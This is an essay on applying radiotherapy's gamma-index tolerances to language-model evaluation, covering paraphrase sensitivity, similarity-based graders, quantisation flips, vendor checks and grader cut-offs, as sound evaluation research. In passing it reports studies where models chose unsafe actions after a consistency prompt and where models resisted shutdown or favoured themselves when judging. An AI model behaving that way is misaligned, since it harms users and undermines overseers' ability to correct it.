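$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{max}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

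Here $V$ is the system's score, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average score of a random system, and $V_{\text{max}}$ is a perfect score. The result is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

The same arithmetic works on the SynthRAD results if the water image replaces the random system. For x-rays, the winner's 98.3% becomes 0.92, the 11th-placed entry's 93.8% becomes 0.72, and the last-placed entry's 82.5% becomes 0.20. For protons, the winner gets 0.61 and the last-placed entry gets −0.11. The pass rates all looked fairly high, but the rescaled scores cover most of the range from 0, which is no better than the water image, to 1, which is perfect.

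This correction can show that a tolerance is too generous, but not what it should be. The better-founded tolerances in these cases come from evidence about variation that doesn't matter, such as the distance between two experts' outlines or the change in a patient's anatomy between scans, which researchers measured without using the output they were grading. Under point-adjust, the tolerance is the length of the anomaly, which isn't necessarily related to how late an alarm can be and still be useful. An operator who has ten minutes to shut down a pump needs a ten-minute limit, whether the fault lasts an hour or a day.

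## Building a gamma-style criterion for model behaviour

To apply the gamma index to a language model, an evaluator needs substitutes for dose and distance. The version below illustrates one way to choose them and is not an established method.

### The construction

A test case consists of a prompt and a requirement from the specification that the output should meet. A grader gives each output a behaviour score $b$, from 0 (fully meets the requirement) to 10 (severely violates it). If the reference is another model instead of a specification, $b$ is the difference between the two models' scores.

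The evaluator then collects neighbours of the test case, such as paraphrases of the prompt, and measures how far each one is from the original. This displacement, $d$, is zero for the original itself. With a behaviour tolerance $\Delta B$ and a displacement tolerance $\Delta d$, the rest works as in radiotherapy:

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{d^2}{\Delta d^2} + \frac{b^2}{\Delta B^2}}, \qquad \gamma = \min \Gamma$$

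The case passes if $\gamma \le 1$, and the pass rate is the percentage of cases that pass.

Suppose the behaviour tolerance is 1 point. An output that scores 6 on the original prompt has a $\Gamma$ of 6. If the output for a paraphrase half a displacement tolerance away scores 0.5, its $\Gamma$ is 0.71, and the case passes regardless of the score on the original prompt.

Gamma compares the dose at a nearby point with the reference dose at the original point, so the grader has to judge the output for a neighbouring input by the requirement for the original input.

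The most similar published criterion comes from engineering. Engineers often design control software, such as a car's fuel controller, as a simplified model, then check that the finished product behaves like it. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines two outputs as (τ, ε)-close if every value in one has a counterpart in the other that differs by less than ε and occurs less than τ earlier or later. These tolerances form a rectangle instead of gamma's ellipse. Each output is also checked against the other, so the rule would catch an error like the 4 mm strip of excess dose. Abbas and colleagues justify the two tolerances by noting that clock drift, rounding and cheap components inevitably cause small errors.

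### Distance between prompts

The distance between prompts is one candidate for displacement. Suppose a user asks for the opening hours of a specific branch of a museum, and the model asks which branch they mean. When the request is worded slightly differently, the model gives the hours immediately. The user has lost a few seconds, and few people would object if the evaluator passed the case.

Now suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and the model gives an adult dose. If the parent writes "two-year-old" instead, the model gives the right dose. The displacement is just as small, so the criterion passes this case too.

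Small changes in wording often affect whether a model responds safely. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, each written in five wordings. On average, all five wordings got a safe response for 53.2% of requests, none did for 21.4%, and the results were mixed for the other 25.4%. If all five wordings were within the displacement tolerance, the criterion would also pass the mixed requests, and the pass rate would be 78.6%. An evaluator who required a safe response to every wording would report 53.2%.

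The average over many prompts can hide these changes. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded 370 harmful requests in four ways, including a Chinese translation and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response to the original wording but an unsafe response to at least one rewording. Yet each model's overall rate of unsafe responses usually changed little, and no single rewording was the most dangerous for every model.

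*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour, and found no statistically reliable effect of paraphrasing in four models. This is compatible with the flips that Zhou and colleagues found, because individual answers can change in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

Prompts can also be close in wording but call for opposite behaviour. Uppaal and colleagues, for example, wrote benign and malicious versions of the same task. Suppose a specification requires a model to help an administrator test the passwords on their own network, but to refuse someone who wants to break into a neighbour's. A model that does the reverse could pass both cases, because the search would find the required refusal at the benign prompt and the required help at the malicious one. To prevent this, the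 evaluator has to limit the search to nearby prompts with the same requirement, and the distance between texts doesn't show which prompts those are.

### Difference in wording between outputs

The evaluator could instead keep the prompt fixed and measure how far the output's wording is from an approved answer, but this displacement can be smaller for a dangerous error than for a harmless rewording. If the approved answer is "Your appointment is at 3 pm", the model could write "We'll see you at 15:00", which is worded very differently but harmless. If the approved instruction is to withhold a drug and the model writes "administer", only one word has changed, but the patient gets the drug.

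A single output also leaves nothing to search, so any difference in wording adds to $\Gamma$, and a correct answer in new words scores worse than one that copies the approved text. In radiotherapy, the search moves away from the reference point only if that gives a better match. To search here, the evaluator would have to sample several outputs and keep the best, which rewards luck.

### The order of an agent's steps

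For an agent, displacement could be a shift in time, naturally measured in seconds or steps. Suppose an agent should list some old files, ask the user to confirm, back up the files and then delete them, but it makes the backup before asking. The request for confirmation comes one step late but still before the deletion, so the user can stop the agent from deleting the files.

In another task, the agent should list the files, back up the most important ones, ask the user to confirm and then delete everything. Instead, it deletes the files before asking. The request is again one step late, but this time the files that weren't backed up are gone. A tolerance based only on the number of steps gives the same result for both delays.

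Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, point out that (τ, ε)-closeness does not preserve the order of events. Their alternative, the Skorokhod metric, allows the timeline to be stretched or compressed but keeps events in order. A similar rule for agents would flag a deletion that came before the confirmation, but it would also flag a harmless backup that came before the confirmation. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator would have to list which steps must stay in order. With that list, a program can check directly whether the agent asked before it deleted anything, without computing a distance.

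Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if two outputs are close and one meets a requirement, the other meets a slightly relaxed version of it. Suppose a model of a controller closes a valve within 5 seconds of an alarm, and the real controller's timing is never off by more than 1 second. The alarm and the valve can each shift by a second, so the real valve closes within 7 seconds, and an engineer can decide whether that is safe. But relaxing "ask before deleting" by one step in the same way gives "ask no later than one step after deleting", which is useless to the user.

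### What the transfer requires

For the criterion to make sense, at least four conditions must hold. Cases a small distance apart must require the same behaviour. The behaviour score must be reliable. A displacement equal to the full distance tolerance must be about as bad as misbehaviour equal to the full behaviour tolerance. And there must be a reason why good behaviour in a nearby case excuses bad behaviour in the case being tested.

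Graders are not yet reliable enough to use without checking. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved the exceptions in a safety policy to the front without changing their content. This changed up to 9.1% of some judge models' verdicts, beyond the normal variation between runs. The reordering had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but 6.3% of its verdicts still varied between runs.

Uppaal and colleagues compared their grader's scores with human scores on a harm scale from 0 to 3. On ambiguous requests, the grader's scores differed from the human ones by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.56 between each person and the others. Grading errors distort the result more when the criterion keeps only the lowest score, because the search tends to pick a neighbour that the grader judged too leniently.

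Setting the exchange rate between the two tolerances is also a problem. Physicists can at least argue about whether a 3% dose error is as bad as a 3 mm displacement, but it is much harder to say what change in wording is as bad as one point of misbehaviour.

*A method for quantitative evaluations of scanning‐proton dose distributions* avoids the exchange rate. It argues that dividing by the tolerances hides whether dose or distance caused a result. Instead, it fixes a search distance and reports the smallest dose deviation within it, in units of dose. An AI evaluator could similarly report the lowest behaviour score within a fixed distance. That would be easier to interpret, but it would still ignore the output the user got.

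Physicists have a good reason to ignore small displacements in radiotherapy. Miften and colleagues explain that the position of the patient, and of the tumour and organs inside the body, is always somewhat uncertain. If the patient may be 2 mm out of place anyway, a dose pattern that is 2 mm out of place is probably not much worse. The displacement may also come from the physicist putting the film or detector in slightly the wrong place, rather than from the treatment.

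A language model's user gets only the answer to the prompt they sent. If a parent asks about a dose for a toddler, gets an adult dose and follows it, a correct answer to a paraphrase of the question does not undo the harm.

Wording is uncertain too, since the evaluator doesn't know whether parents will write "toddler" or "two-year-old", and this is a good reason to test both. But if some parents will use each wording, the evaluator needs the average result, or the worst one if the harm is severe, because the best result describes only the luckiest users. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), which compares systems with random outputs, takes the worst case when the tester has no information about the input.

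### Brittle behaviour

In radiotherapy, the largest dose error that can pass grows with the slope of the dose. The same formula applies here. Suppose the behaviour score changes steadily by $s$ points over one displacement tolerance, and the behaviour tolerance is 1 point. The largest score that can pass is then $\sqrt{1 + s^2}$:

| Change in score over one displacement tolerance | Largest score that can pass |
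|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 9.1 |

A model that behaves the same way on all similar prompts can fail for missing the requirement by only 1 point, while a model whose behaviour changes abruptly between them can pass with a violation of 9 out of 10. The second model should be judged more strictly, because abrupt changes make a model harder to test and its behaviour with real users harder to predict.

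If the score drops suddenly instead of steadily, an output can pass no matter how bad it is, because it needs only one neighbour within the displacement tolerance that scores 0.

*History Anchors* (2026) gives an example of an abrupt change. It put models in 100 scenarios where they had to choose between four actions after a history of three harmful steps. With a neutral system prompt, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When one added sentence asked them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, they chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time.

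If the evaluator tests the longer prompt and counts the neutral one as a neighbour, all of those failures pass. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose an unsafe action in 48% of scenarios even with the neutral prompt, so only about half of its failures would pass. It is fair that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the more consistently unsafe model, would get a lower pass rate, but the other four models would get a perfect one.

An evaluator could reasonably reply that the extra sentence is a new instruction, so the two prompts shouldn't count as neighbours. But if distance is measured by how much of the text changed, they could easily count as close.

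An evaluator could still use steep slopes to decide which prompts need more testing, whereas a gamma-style criterion would use them to excuse larger errors. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a model's slope to calculate an upper bound on how much the log probabilities of its output can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The bound was high because the models' internal layers did not group such prompts together. A high bound doesn't prove that the difference is large, but the bound did correlate with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

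### Searching among random outputs

Suppose a model meets a requirement only 30% of the time, whatever the wording, and the evaluator tries 10 neighbours. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

so the model would have a pass rate of about 97%, provided that all the neighbours are within the displacement tolerance. If the evaluator required all 10 to pass, the rate would be below 0.001%. The average would still be 30%.

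The number of neighbours strongly affects the pass rate. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one pass with 10 neighbours and an 88% chance with 20. A developer could therefore raise the pass rate by writing more paraphrases, without changing the model.

In practice, a model that fails on one wording of a request is more likely to fail on similar wordings. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if results for their five wordings had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have got at least one unsafe response, depending on the model. The actual figures were 12% to 28%. The search would therefore usually inflate the pass rate by less than in the example.

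Repeated attempts at the same prompt are also a problem, because their displacement is zero and the criterion just takes the best one.

### Text similarity as the distance

Any version that compares prompts or outputs needs a way to measure the distance between two texts. Developers already use several measures of text similarity to grade answers, with a fixed threshold for passing.

The simplest measures count shared words. Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators (classic)* describes one that calculates an F1 score from the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. By default, an answer passes at 0.5. Microsoft's example has the reference "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." The first row below is Microsoft's, and the other two apply the same formula to shorter answers:

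| Answer | F1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| According to wikipedia, Marie Curie was not born in Paris but in Warsaw. | 0.63 | Pass |
| Warsaw. | 0.29 | Fail |
| Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw. | 0.92 | Pass |

The false answer gets the highest score, and a correct one-word answer fails.

The choice of measure can also change whether an answer passes. Microsoft grades the long answer with two other word-based measures, BLEU and METEOR. The answer scores 0.16 on BLEU and 0.86 on METEOR, and fails both because the thresholds in those examples are 0.3 and 0.9. A language model that grades similarity of meaning gives the same answer 4 out of 5, above the default pass mark of 3.

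Other tools compare embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a text encoder produces from texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and identical texts score 1. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications with language models, has an evaluator that by default passes answers that score at least 0.8.

LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* shows how embedding similarity can pass a wrong answer. "The sky is yellow" scores 0.92 against "The sky is blue", so it passes the example's threshold of 0.6 and would also pass at 0.8. In another example, an answer saying there isn't enough context to reply scores 0.72 against an explanation of why the sky is blue. The useful part of the scale can therefore be narrow. The page warns that a high score doesn't mean the answer is correct.

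Sentence embeddings handle negation particularly poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposite statements often appear in the same contexts.

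Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that was supposed to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. The check missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. Its alarm threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.60, but none of the 56 edits scored below 0.83. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The edits that the check ranked worst included changes from "must" to "should" and changes to quantities.

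A stricter threshold would not solve this, because it would tend to reject good paraphrases before it rejected reversed instructions. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, an instruction and its reversal shared about 72% of their distinct words, while an instruction and a faithful rewrite shared about 6%. With LlamaIndex's default threshold, between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers passed, depending on the encoder.

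Better encoders help somewhat. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases matched for word overlap, the two strongest encoders separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. But putting one of the strong encoders into the deployed check did not fix it, because real reversals and paraphrases differ in word overlap. The audit used only 10 pairs of texts per condition and one deployed system, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that further training on examples of negation substantially improved an encoder's results on negation tests.

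A gamma-style criterion that measures displacement by embedding distance can put an instruction closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase. If the evaluator also scores behaviour by text similarity, the score and the displacement measure much the same thing, and the reversed instruction does well on both.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for an answer that doesn't depend on wording. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the researchers added specific values to the problems and graded the resulting numbers. They decided against having a language model compare the formulas because it could introduce its own errors.

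### When the reference is wrong

The gamma index measures disagreement with a reference, so it is only as reliable as that reference. In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong than it had. They consulted the experts who had written those problems and found subtle errors in their solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

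Each of those errors had lowered the model's score by two percentage points. Wider tolerances would not have been a good fix. The model's answers were not near misses of a correct reference, and a tolerance wide enough to accept them would also have accepted wrong answers to other problems.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong. If a model gets 20% of the questions wrong, errors in the key cause roughly one in six of the disagreements between the model and the key. If the model gets only 1% wrong, they cause about four in five. An evaluator who counts every disagreement as the model's mistake is then mostly measuring the quality of the key.

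The prompt can be at fault too. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which mathematical conventions to use, so they accepted the conventions that appeared in the agents' answers. This was fair because the problems allowed more than one reading, but it made the accepted range depend partly on the outputs under test. A convention that no agent used might still be marked wrong.

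The fault can be harder to find with a written specification. The physicists could redo the calculation and agree on the answer, but when a judge model marked CPR instructions as a violation, the researchers had to decide what the specification was meant to say.

### Two versions of one model

The criterion is most defensible for comparing two versions of one model whose responses should differ only in wording. For example, a company that serves a quantised copy of a model wants to know whether the copy still behaves like the original.

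It is reasonable to accept a nearby match in this case because the original's wording changes from one run to the next, and the company is happy with any of its answers. A copy whose answers fall within the same range is no worse. Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of variation by sending 370 harmful requests to two models five times each, with the randomness setting at zero. For DeepSeek-V3, 98% of the repeats had different wording. But neither model later gave an unsafe response to a request it had first answered safely.

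The evaluator can therefore run the original several times, measure how much its wording varies, and use that variation as the displacement tolerance. Nikolov and colleagues similarly based their tolerances on the differences between experts' outlines. Using the original's own variation also gives the distance a meaningful unit, even if the measure of text similarity is crude.

For each output from the copy, the evaluator should look for a match among the original's outputs. Every output from the copy needs a match, so a harmful one can't pass just because another output matched. If the copy writes "administer" where the original always writes "withhold", the case fails as long as the grader notices the difference. A second search, from the original's outputs to the copy's, would show whether the copy has lost something, such as a habit of asking for clarification.

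Measuring wording can reveal problems that a grader's behaviour score misses. Abbas and colleagues note that specifications leave much of a complex system's behaviour undefined, so a product can meet every requirement and still do something undesirable. They recommend also comparing the product with a trusted model. If a quantised copy starts to ramble or switches language halfway through an answer, a grader that checks only for safety may not detect the change, but the distance from the original model's wording will probably increase.

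Searching for the best match ignores how often each behaviour occurs. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time. In 100 samples, the chance that at least one is harmful is 63%. If one is, the copy could give that answer every time and always match a sample from the original. The evaluator therefore also has to compare how often the two versions give harmful answers.

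## How tolerances change results for language models

In this invented example, an evaluator applies the criterion from the previous section to 1,000 test cases, but with behaviour scores from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10. The slope is the rate at which the score falls as the prompt changes. With a slope of 2, a neighbouring prompt at a displacement of 0.1 scores 0.2 lower than the original.

There are 900 routine cases with a score of 0.02 and a slope of 0, 80 borderline cases with a score of 0.30 and a slope of 2, and 20 severe cases with a score of 0.80 and a slope of 4. The formula for a straight slope gives

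$$\gamma = \frac{b}{\sqrt{\Delta B^2 + g^2 \Delta d^2}}$$

where $b$ is the behaviour score and $g$ the slope. With a behaviour tolerance $\Delta B$ of 0.10, the γ values at three displacement tolerances $\Delta d$ are:

| | Δd = 0.20 | Δd = 0.15 | Δd = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (900 cases) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Borderline (80 cases) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Severe (20 cases) | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.94 |
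| Pass rate | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Pass rate without routine cases | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The model's outputs are the same in all three columns. At a displacement tolerance of 0.15, every severe case fails, but the model still meets a 95% limit. At 0.20, the severe cases pass too.

The pass rate rises in two jumps, at displacement tolerances of about 0.14 and 0.198. An evaluator who tried 0.15 and 0.19 would get 98% both times and might conclude that the tolerance hardly matters.

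Tightening the behaviour tolerance doesn't make the severe cases fail. If the evaluator halves it to 0.05 and leaves the displacement tolerance at 0.20, γ rises to 0.40 for the routine cases, 0.74 for the borderline ones and 0.998 for the severe ones, so the pass rate is still 100%. At a behaviour tolerance of 0.01, the 900 routine cases fail and the 20 severe ones still pass. With a slope of 4, a severe case's score of 0.80 falls to zero at a displacement of 0.20, so the search can find a faultless output within the displacement tolerance however tight the behaviour tolerance is.

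The mix of cases also affects the pass rate, as it did in the radiotherapy examples with large low-dose regions. At a displacement tolerance of 0.10, adding 1,000 more routine cases would raise the pass rate from 90% to 95%. That would meet the limit even though every borderline and severe case would still fail.

Evaluations of language models have used limits on scores, differences between models and pass rates. Some of the results show directly what happens when a limit changes. No case in the studies below passes because a neighbouring prompt gave a better result, so the studies are relevant to the displacement tolerance only by analogy.

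### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Developers often treat a compressed model as equivalent to the original if its accuracy on standard question sets is within a percentage point or two of the original's. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by also counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

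The researchers highlight a comparison of six quantisation methods on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which stored the model's weights in 8 bits, left nearly all answers unchanged. When they removed layers from a model, accuracy on one test barely changed at first, while flips increased almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

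Compressing a model can correct as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression shifts the probabilities slightly, which can swap the two choices only if they were close. In Llama2-70b, the gap averaged 0.758 on questions the model got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong, so its wrong answers were less stable. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

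Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right. After compression, 30 of its right answers become wrong, 30 of its wrong answers become right, and another 30 change from one wrong option to another. The compressed model also gets 600 right, but 90 of its answers have changed, including 60 that flipped between right and wrong.

A limit on the change in accuracy therefore allows far more change than its size suggests, because gains and losses cancel. A limit on flips avoids this, but the result depends on what counts as a flip. The researchers left out changes between two wrong answers, and report that including them would raise the flip rate by 43% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 19% on another test. A copy with a flip rate of 8% on MMLU under the narrower definition would meet a 10% limit, but under the wider definition its rate would be about 11.4% and it would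 fail.

The share of answers that flip also depends on the type of question. With the same 4-bit method, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3–6% on an easier test of physical common sense. On grade-school mathematics problems, which require several steps of reasoning, 12–30% flipped for two methods. A company that checks its compressed model on easy questions will underestimate how many answers flip when customers ask harder ones.

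When Dutta and colleagues had compressed models hold short conversations, those with many flips also produced noticeably worse text, according to both GPT-4's scores and the researchers' own reading. This supports using flips as a warning sign even when it doesn't matter which questions a model gets right, although the flip rate doesn't measure how harmful the changed answers are.

### What a limit on divergence allows

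Developers also compare the two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). They usually report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the original's probabilities to the copy's, weighted by the original's. Total variation, another measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If the original gives "yes" 55% and "no" 45%, and the copy reverses those figures, the total variation is 0.10 and the most likely token changes from "yes" to "no".

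Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how many changed decisions each measure implies, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Each copy and its original were given the same text, and a flip was any position where the copy's most likely next token differed from the original's. This definition of "flip" is broader than the one used for right and wrong answers.

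The flip rate was close to the total variation. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies, so a developer who accepts a total variation of 0.02 can expect about 1.8% to 2.6% of tokens to change.

KL divergence is harder to interpret. For small changes in the model's internal scores, it grows with the square of the change, while the flip rate grows in proportion to the change. The flip rate is therefore roughly a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. That constant ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text, so at a KL divergence of 0.01, between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens would change.

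Because of the square root, tightening a KL limit also reduces the permitted flips by a smaller proportion than the limit itself. Halving the limit reduces the permitted flips by only about 30%, and the limit has to be divided by four to halve them.

The same tolerance on the same scale therefore allows four times as much change in one setting as in another. Ranking compressed copies by KL divergence can also give the opposite order from ranking them by flip rate. Almeida Felicio took pairs of compression results from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. In 11% of the pairs, the copy with the lower KL divergence had changed more decisions. With total variation, this happened in 1% of the pairs.

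The simple relationship for total variation has limits. On computer code, the ratio fell below one for two of the models added in a later test. The count of flips also treats all tokens alike, so replacing "big" with "large" counts the same as replacing "withhold" with "administer". Almeida Felicio similarly points out that the compression methods change about the same number of decisions, but the consequences of those changes may differ.

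Some flips occur without compression, when an operator changes the serving software, restarts it or processes requests in different batches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how small a decision-making model can get before its decisions change, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland on these flips. They count only the flips beyond this background level as an effect of quantisation. If restarts alone changed 1% of a model's answers, a limit of 0.5% would reject even the uncompressed model.

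### Testing whether two models are the same

A customer who uses a model over the internet can usually see only its outputs, not its probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) therefore compares outputs from the provider with outputs from a trusted copy of the model. It uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. The auditor calculates how unlikely the difference between the two sets would be if the models were identical. To study candidate tests, the researchers released a million outputs from five models, including outputs from quantised and watermarked copies and from versions served by companies.

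*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. The researchers tested eight model configurations from three providers on mathematics, science and safety prompts, using a 5% significance level to reject equality. One provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions on the mathematics and science questions. A separate method, which identifies a model from the style of its responses, also found deviations in those two.

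The 5% level is the rate of false alarms the auditor accepts, not a tolerance for differences in behaviour. An auditor who ran 20 such tests on a faithful provider would expect one rejection by chance. The test doesn't set how large a difference is acceptable, so in practice that depends on the number of samples. With enough samples, a test sensitive to wording will reject a copy whose only difference is that it writes "okay" slightly more often than the original.

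With few samples, a test can miss a real difference. Suppose the original model never gives a certain harmful answer and the copy gives it 2% of the time. The answer has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 samples from the copy, in which case no test of those samples can detect it. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the outputs the auditor sampled.

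### How closely vendors must match Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can run them and sell access. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks whether these vendors' versions behave like Moonshot's own. Moonshot was concerned that customers choose vendors by price and speed and overlook differences in accuracy.

The verifier mainly tests tool calls, in which a model uses another program, for example to search a database. One measure, trigger similarity, is how closely the vendor's model matches the official one in when it calls a tool. The other, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls in the correct format. The documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit that includes the test, gives 0.73 as the rough threshold for acceptable trigger similarity.

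A later page, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, refers to an F1 score calculated from the official results. If trigger similarity is that score, 0.73 is a loose limit. In a test in November 2025, 1,958 responses from the official service ended in a tool call. A vendor with the same number of calls could meet the limit if only about 1,430 of them were for the same requests. It would miss about 530 of the official calls and make about 530 that the official model didn't.

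There may be a good reason for such a loose limit. Moonshot ran the test at a randomness setting of 1.0, so even the official model would presumably make some different decisions on a second run. A much stricter limit might therefore reject faithful vendors. Comparing two official runs would show whether it would.

Schema accuracy can't make up for a loose limit on trigger similarity, because it measures only the format of the calls a model makes, not whether it missed calls it should have made. The vendor Fireworks had 100% schema accuracy, but its model made 1,703 tool calls, 13% fewer than the official one. Even if all of those calls matched official ones, the F1 score could be no higher than 0.93.

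Neither measure checks the contents of the tool calls. A vendor's model could score perfectly on both while issuing a refund of 1,000 where the official model issues 100. EvalScope notes that the dataset keeps the official tool calls so that future measures can compare their contents.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the vendor has degraded the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer used the verifier to investigate faulty tool calls when running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The engineer recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the text the model reads.

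Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. It includes reference scores for the official service, such as 98.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, and 91.0% on a test of reading text in images. The reference scores are useful for finding large faults, but a vendor that matches the average may still answer individual questions differently, as the compressed models did.

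### Scores against a specification

When the reference is a specification, results depend on how judges reach a verdict and which situations the evaluator includes. In the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, which covered 16 models from six companies, the judges gave a confidence score with each true-or-false verdict, but the adherence score used only the verdict. A response that barely satisfied the judge therefore counted as much as one that clearly did, much as a point that barely passes the composite dose test counts the same as one that passes easily.

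For their main comparison of companies, the researchers averaged the results from three judges. Other ways of combining the results could give different scores. If all three judges accept 80 out of 100 responses, two accept another ten, and only one accepts the last ten, the average is 90%. Requiring a majority also gives 90%, but requiring all three to agree gives 80%, and requiring only one gives 100%. None of these rules is obviously right for every statement in a specification. The average may be fine for a statement about tone, but a single judge's objection might deserve a person's attention if the statement is about helping with weapons.

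*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows how much the choice of situations can affect results. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favour one value over another and collected responses from twelve models. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often.

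Suppose a model commits violations in 1% of scenarios where different models mostly agree and in 10% of those where they disagree. A suite with 900 of the first kind and 100 of the second would have a violation rate of 1.9%, or a pass rate of 98.1%. With equal numbers of each, the pass rate would be 94.5%. Under a 95% limit, the model would pass on the first suite and fail on the second, although its behaviour was the same.

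The routine cases in the invented example had the same effect, so this study supports that part of the example fairly well. It doesn't support the steep slopes, because it measured disagreement between twelve models given the same scenario, not changes in one model's behaviour when the wording changes. The researchers also attribute some of the inconsistency to contradictory principles and ambiguous passages in the specifications. A stricter tolerance would count more of these cases as failures without making the specifications any clearer.

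### Cut-offs on grader scores

The closest published equivalent of a behaviour tolerance is a cut-off on a grader's score. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tests for a behaviour the researcher specifies, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios and plays the user, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the percentage of conversations that score 7 or more, so a high rate is bad.

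The researchers used Bloom to test 16 models for four kinds of misbehaviour, running three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.5 had an elicitation rate of 10% for self-preservation, which includes resisting shutdown, while Claude Opus 4.1 had 85%. A slightly different cut-off would probably not change which of those two did better. But most of OpenAI's models scored between 53% and 61% for favouring themselves when asked to judge impartially, and a different cut-off could easily change their order.

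One set of results in the report shows how much the cut-off can matter. The researchers had instructed a model to show excessive optimism in some contexts. According to Bloom's automatically written summary, 60% of the model's conversations scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9. The usual cut-off of 7 gives an elicitation rate of 24%. A cut-off of 4 would give 40% for the same conversations and scores, because every conversation outside the lowest group would count.

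A cut-off also makes the result depend on how high or low the judge tends to score. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But rank correlation measures only how similarly two judges order the conversations. A judge that scored every conversation one point higher than a person did would have a perfect rank correlation, yet it would put every conversation the person scored 6 over the cut-off.

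The researchers also grouped scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups, and they argue that agreement at the extremes is what matters when using a threshold. That is reasonable if most conversations score near 1 or 10, but if many score 6 or 7, the rate depends mainly on the part of the scale where the judge and people agree less.

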